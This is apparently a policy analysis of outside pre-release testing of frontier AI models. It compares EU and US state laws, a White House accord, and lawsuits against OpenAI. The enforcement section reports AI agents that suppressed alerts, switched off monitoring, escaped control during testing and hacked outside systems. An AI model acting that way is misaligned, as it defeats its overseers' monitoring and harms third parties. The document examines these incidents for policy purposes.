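AISI is the best-funded body of its kind, has tested leading models for years and has long-standing arrangements with the main developers, but this did not guarantee it access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan announced AISI's access to the latest models 41 days after Mythos 5.1 was released, which is quick for a diplomatic dispute but far too slow for testing before a launch. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, he told reporters that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

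Companies and governments have also kept many voluntary arrangements going under pressure. AISI tested Astra during the same weeks that it lost access to Mythos 5.1, and CAISI kept testing through changes of director, name and supervisor. Voluntary access can therefore work for long periods, but testers cannot count on it for a particular model. A refusal is most likely to matter when that model is unusually dangerous.

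American testing may have improved in 2026. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a small civilian centre can, and classified benchmarks may be harder and more realistic than public ones. The reviews may equally be short and superficial, or officials may find serious problems and companies may release the models anyway. The public cannot tell which is true without knowing which models the government tested, for how long, and whether anything changed as a result. SecureBio disclosed how long it tested Astra and that it had to cut the test's scope, and neither detail would help anyone build a weapon.

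## What the law requires of testing

None of the American state laws on advanced AI requires an outsider to test a model before its release. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise to have outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions, but signing is voluntary. The table compares the main texts. The laws identify the most powerful models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

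| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | Developers that sign | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million a year | Large developers, defined much as in California | Large frontier developers |
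| Are capability tests required? | Yes, including adversarial testing | Yes, to at least the state of the art | No set tests; large developers must publish and follow their own method of assessing catastrophic risk | As in California | No set tests; developers must publish a framework |
| Must outsiders test the model? | No | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No | No, but an outsider must audit compliance |
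| When? | No fixed date | Before release and as risks change | Report due by release | Report due by release | Audit every year |
| What must be published? | No test results | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | As in California | Framework |
| Who enforces or checks? | European Commission; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the Act | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | An outside auditor checks compliance |
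| From when? | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Passed in 2026 |

None of these texts requires an outside evaluator's approval before a release. Companies that sign the Code promise to release a model only if the risk is acceptable, but they set the criteria and judge the risk themselves.

### The EU's Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but the developer's own staff may do all the testing.

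The Code describes one way to meet these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, so the company has less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act still binds companies that do not sign, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must still evaluate its models but has not promised to bring in outsiders.

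A company that signs and then skips an outside evaluation does not automatically break the law either. Fines are for breaches of the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the company's other tests fell short of what Article 55 requires.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four kinds of systemic risk that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires evaluators to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, guard against deception by the model, and match the abilities of the people likely to misuse it. A test that used little computing power would be hard to defend under this rule if the likely attacker could use a lot.

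### The rule on outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as the developer's staff, to test a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the evaluators need technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, for example to the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code's minimum of 20 business days applies to most of these evaluations.

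A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the new model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed, or safer. This exemption is reasonable for a minor update, but it could hardly cover a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed in a higher cyber category than any of its earlier models.

The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, which have to start early. The developer may then go ahead without one, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But a company could create the shortage itself by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. For example, if Apollo Research turned down a three-day assessment because it needed to run new experiments, the company should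 have to show that it had also offered more time.

The Code is vague about how much access is enough. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three meanings to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If both readings are right, developers of highly capable models will often have to give evaluators AL2 access, which adds limited access to the model's internals, such as log-probabilities. Most of the outside tests described earlier relied on prompts and answers. However, the Code itself doesn't mention these access levels, so a company could dispute the researchers' interpretation and argue for less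 access.

Developers must also submit a report on the model before release, with details of any outside evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing at all. The AI Office can therefore question a developer's use of an exception, but the public may never learn that the developer used it.

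### What the American states require

SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer has to summarise its assessments and state how far outsiders took part, though the law doesn't require them to take part at all.

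SB 53 also allows developers to weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. It would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its pause commitment in February 2026.

The first public dispute about compliance came that same month, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework did not require those safeguards for this model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Because companies write the rules they have to follow, ambiguous wording in those rules can determine whether a company broke the law.

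California's law covers catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models, which tests before release can miss. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk. The summaries are confidential, and the law does not say how thorough the assessments must be.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Its rules on reporting a loss of control apply only when someone has been injured or killed, and the breach harmed computer systems. A broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of severe harm. It would also have required a yearly outside audit. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both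 bills, says it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given a bad test result a direct legal consequence. Later amendments removed that ban.

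Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer sued over harm from a certified model could have used the certificate in its defence. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek outside review, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. Registration could expose bad auditors, but it would not give auditors access to models.

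### Audits of compliance and tests of capability

Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". This audit determines whether a company followed the law, including its duties regarding its framework, but not what the company's models can do.

Suppose a framework promises a biology test before every release, and extra safeguards if the model scores above 60 per cent. A model scores 55 per cent, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor who checked the records would find that the company had kept its promise. An evaluator might give the same model better tools and more computing time, raise its score to 75 per cent and conclude that it needed the safeguards. But an auditor, unlike an evaluator who saw only the model, should notice if the company had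 released its previous model before anyone looked at the score.

An audit can find few breaches if a company promises little in its framework. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluations "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate". A company could decide that outside testing was not feasible before a particular launch, and an auditor would have little basis to object. Auditors are more useful for checking specific promises, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

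### The White House Accord

Companies could also satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with an audit. Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a statement quoted by ITPro. A company could have its controls assessed every year without letting an outsider test whether a new model can help build a weapon.

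The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not cover developers that did not sign. OpenAI links its November agreements with outside assessors to the accord, but Sam Altman had already promised, more than two weeks before the signing, to admit evaluators, so the company might have made those agreements anyway.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has begun by requesting information. The Act also lets it evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers, so its requests put more pressure on a developer than a letter from a private evaluator does.

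In the United States, officials have mainly relied on older laws against unfair business practices. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A coalition of 15 states also wants answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the company ran it only in internal tests.

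California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public by claiming to monitor its models and test them in secure conditions, and that it refused to give Bonta's office detailed information about other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta cites this disclosure in his case.

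Bonta writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, the company learned of it from an internal alert on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. The court may have to decide which account is right.

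OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its tests better. No court has ruled on the allegations.

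The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each misled customer instead, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. An order to change its tests would probably affect the company more than a $400,000 penalty.

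Such an order could also affect capability testing. One of the complaints against OpenAI is that it "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while it trains models and experiments with them. But evaluators often need a model without safeguards, and the EU's Code lists such models among the things outsiders may need access to. An order that required safeguards in every test would make it harder to find dangerous capabilities. The order could instead require strict isolation and live monitoring whenever safeguards are off, which would address the danger without impeding the tests.

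Four nonprofits had filed their own case on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that develop AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) alleges that AI agents also tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are suing under the same competition law as Bonta, but as private plaintiffs they also have to show that they lost money or property.

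These cases show how a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. A company that publicly claims to monitor every test may be liable for deception if it does not. The risk of being sued encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less, because a vague claim is harder to prove false. A legal duty to test would not give companies this reason to promise less.

### Whether the law should require outside tests

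If the law required developers to have outsiders test their models, evaluators would be in a stronger position, because a developer that gave them too little time could not simply release the model anyway. The requirement would also protect careful companies from rivals that save time by skipping outside tests. *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, argues that outside assessments protect the public and can support innovation. It calls them the most contentious measure in the drafting of the EU's Code, and industry representatives opposed them.

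One objection is that the field has too few qualified evaluators. If ten developers each released three major models a year, and a team of three spent 20 business days testing each model in each of the Code's four risk areas, the work would take 7,200 person-days (30 models × 4 areas × 60 person-days), or about 33 people working full time. Even a small field could supply that many, though not necessarily with the right skills in biology or security. Timing is a harder problem, because if all ten developers released a model in the same month, the work would require 120 evaluators at once. A law could start with the models that show the largest gains in ability, and the fees or public funding that came with it would help more evaluators enter the field.

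Another objection is that nobody knows which tests to require. This is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law. Several leading tests have already become too easy for current models, and Anthropic abandoned the ones it had specified in advance after little more than a year. The EU instead requires state-of-the-art methods, but companies and regulators can disagree about what that means. Lawmakers can more safely set the conditions of a test, such as the minimum time, the model versions provided and the evaluator's right to publish, because these do not depend on which benchmark is best. A test could still be inconclusive, and a law should not treat that result as proof that a model is safe.

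Developers also worry about delay. The release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the delay can be short. OpenAI first warned about the model's cyber abilities on Friday 7 August and released the model on Thursday 3 September. There were 19 weekdays from the day of the warning to the day before release, but SecureBio had access for only four. Outsiders could have had almost the full 20 business days without postponing the launch, if OpenAI had been able to give them secure access at once. The delay would be longer for a company that finishes a model a week before it wants to sell it. It would also hold up defenders waiting to use the model to repair their systems, so a law could give them early access while the tests continue.

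The most serious objection is that companies may comply with the rules without testing their models well. A developer could hire a friendly evaluator, provide the model over a slow connection for 20 days and file a long report. The Code offers limited protection against this because it lets the developer choose the evaluator. A regulator could assign evaluators or inspect a sample of their work, as the public board does for American audit firms. Evaluators would also need the right to tell the regulator when a company refuses them access. Without such checks, mandatory testing could raise public confidence in a model without producing much more evidence about it.
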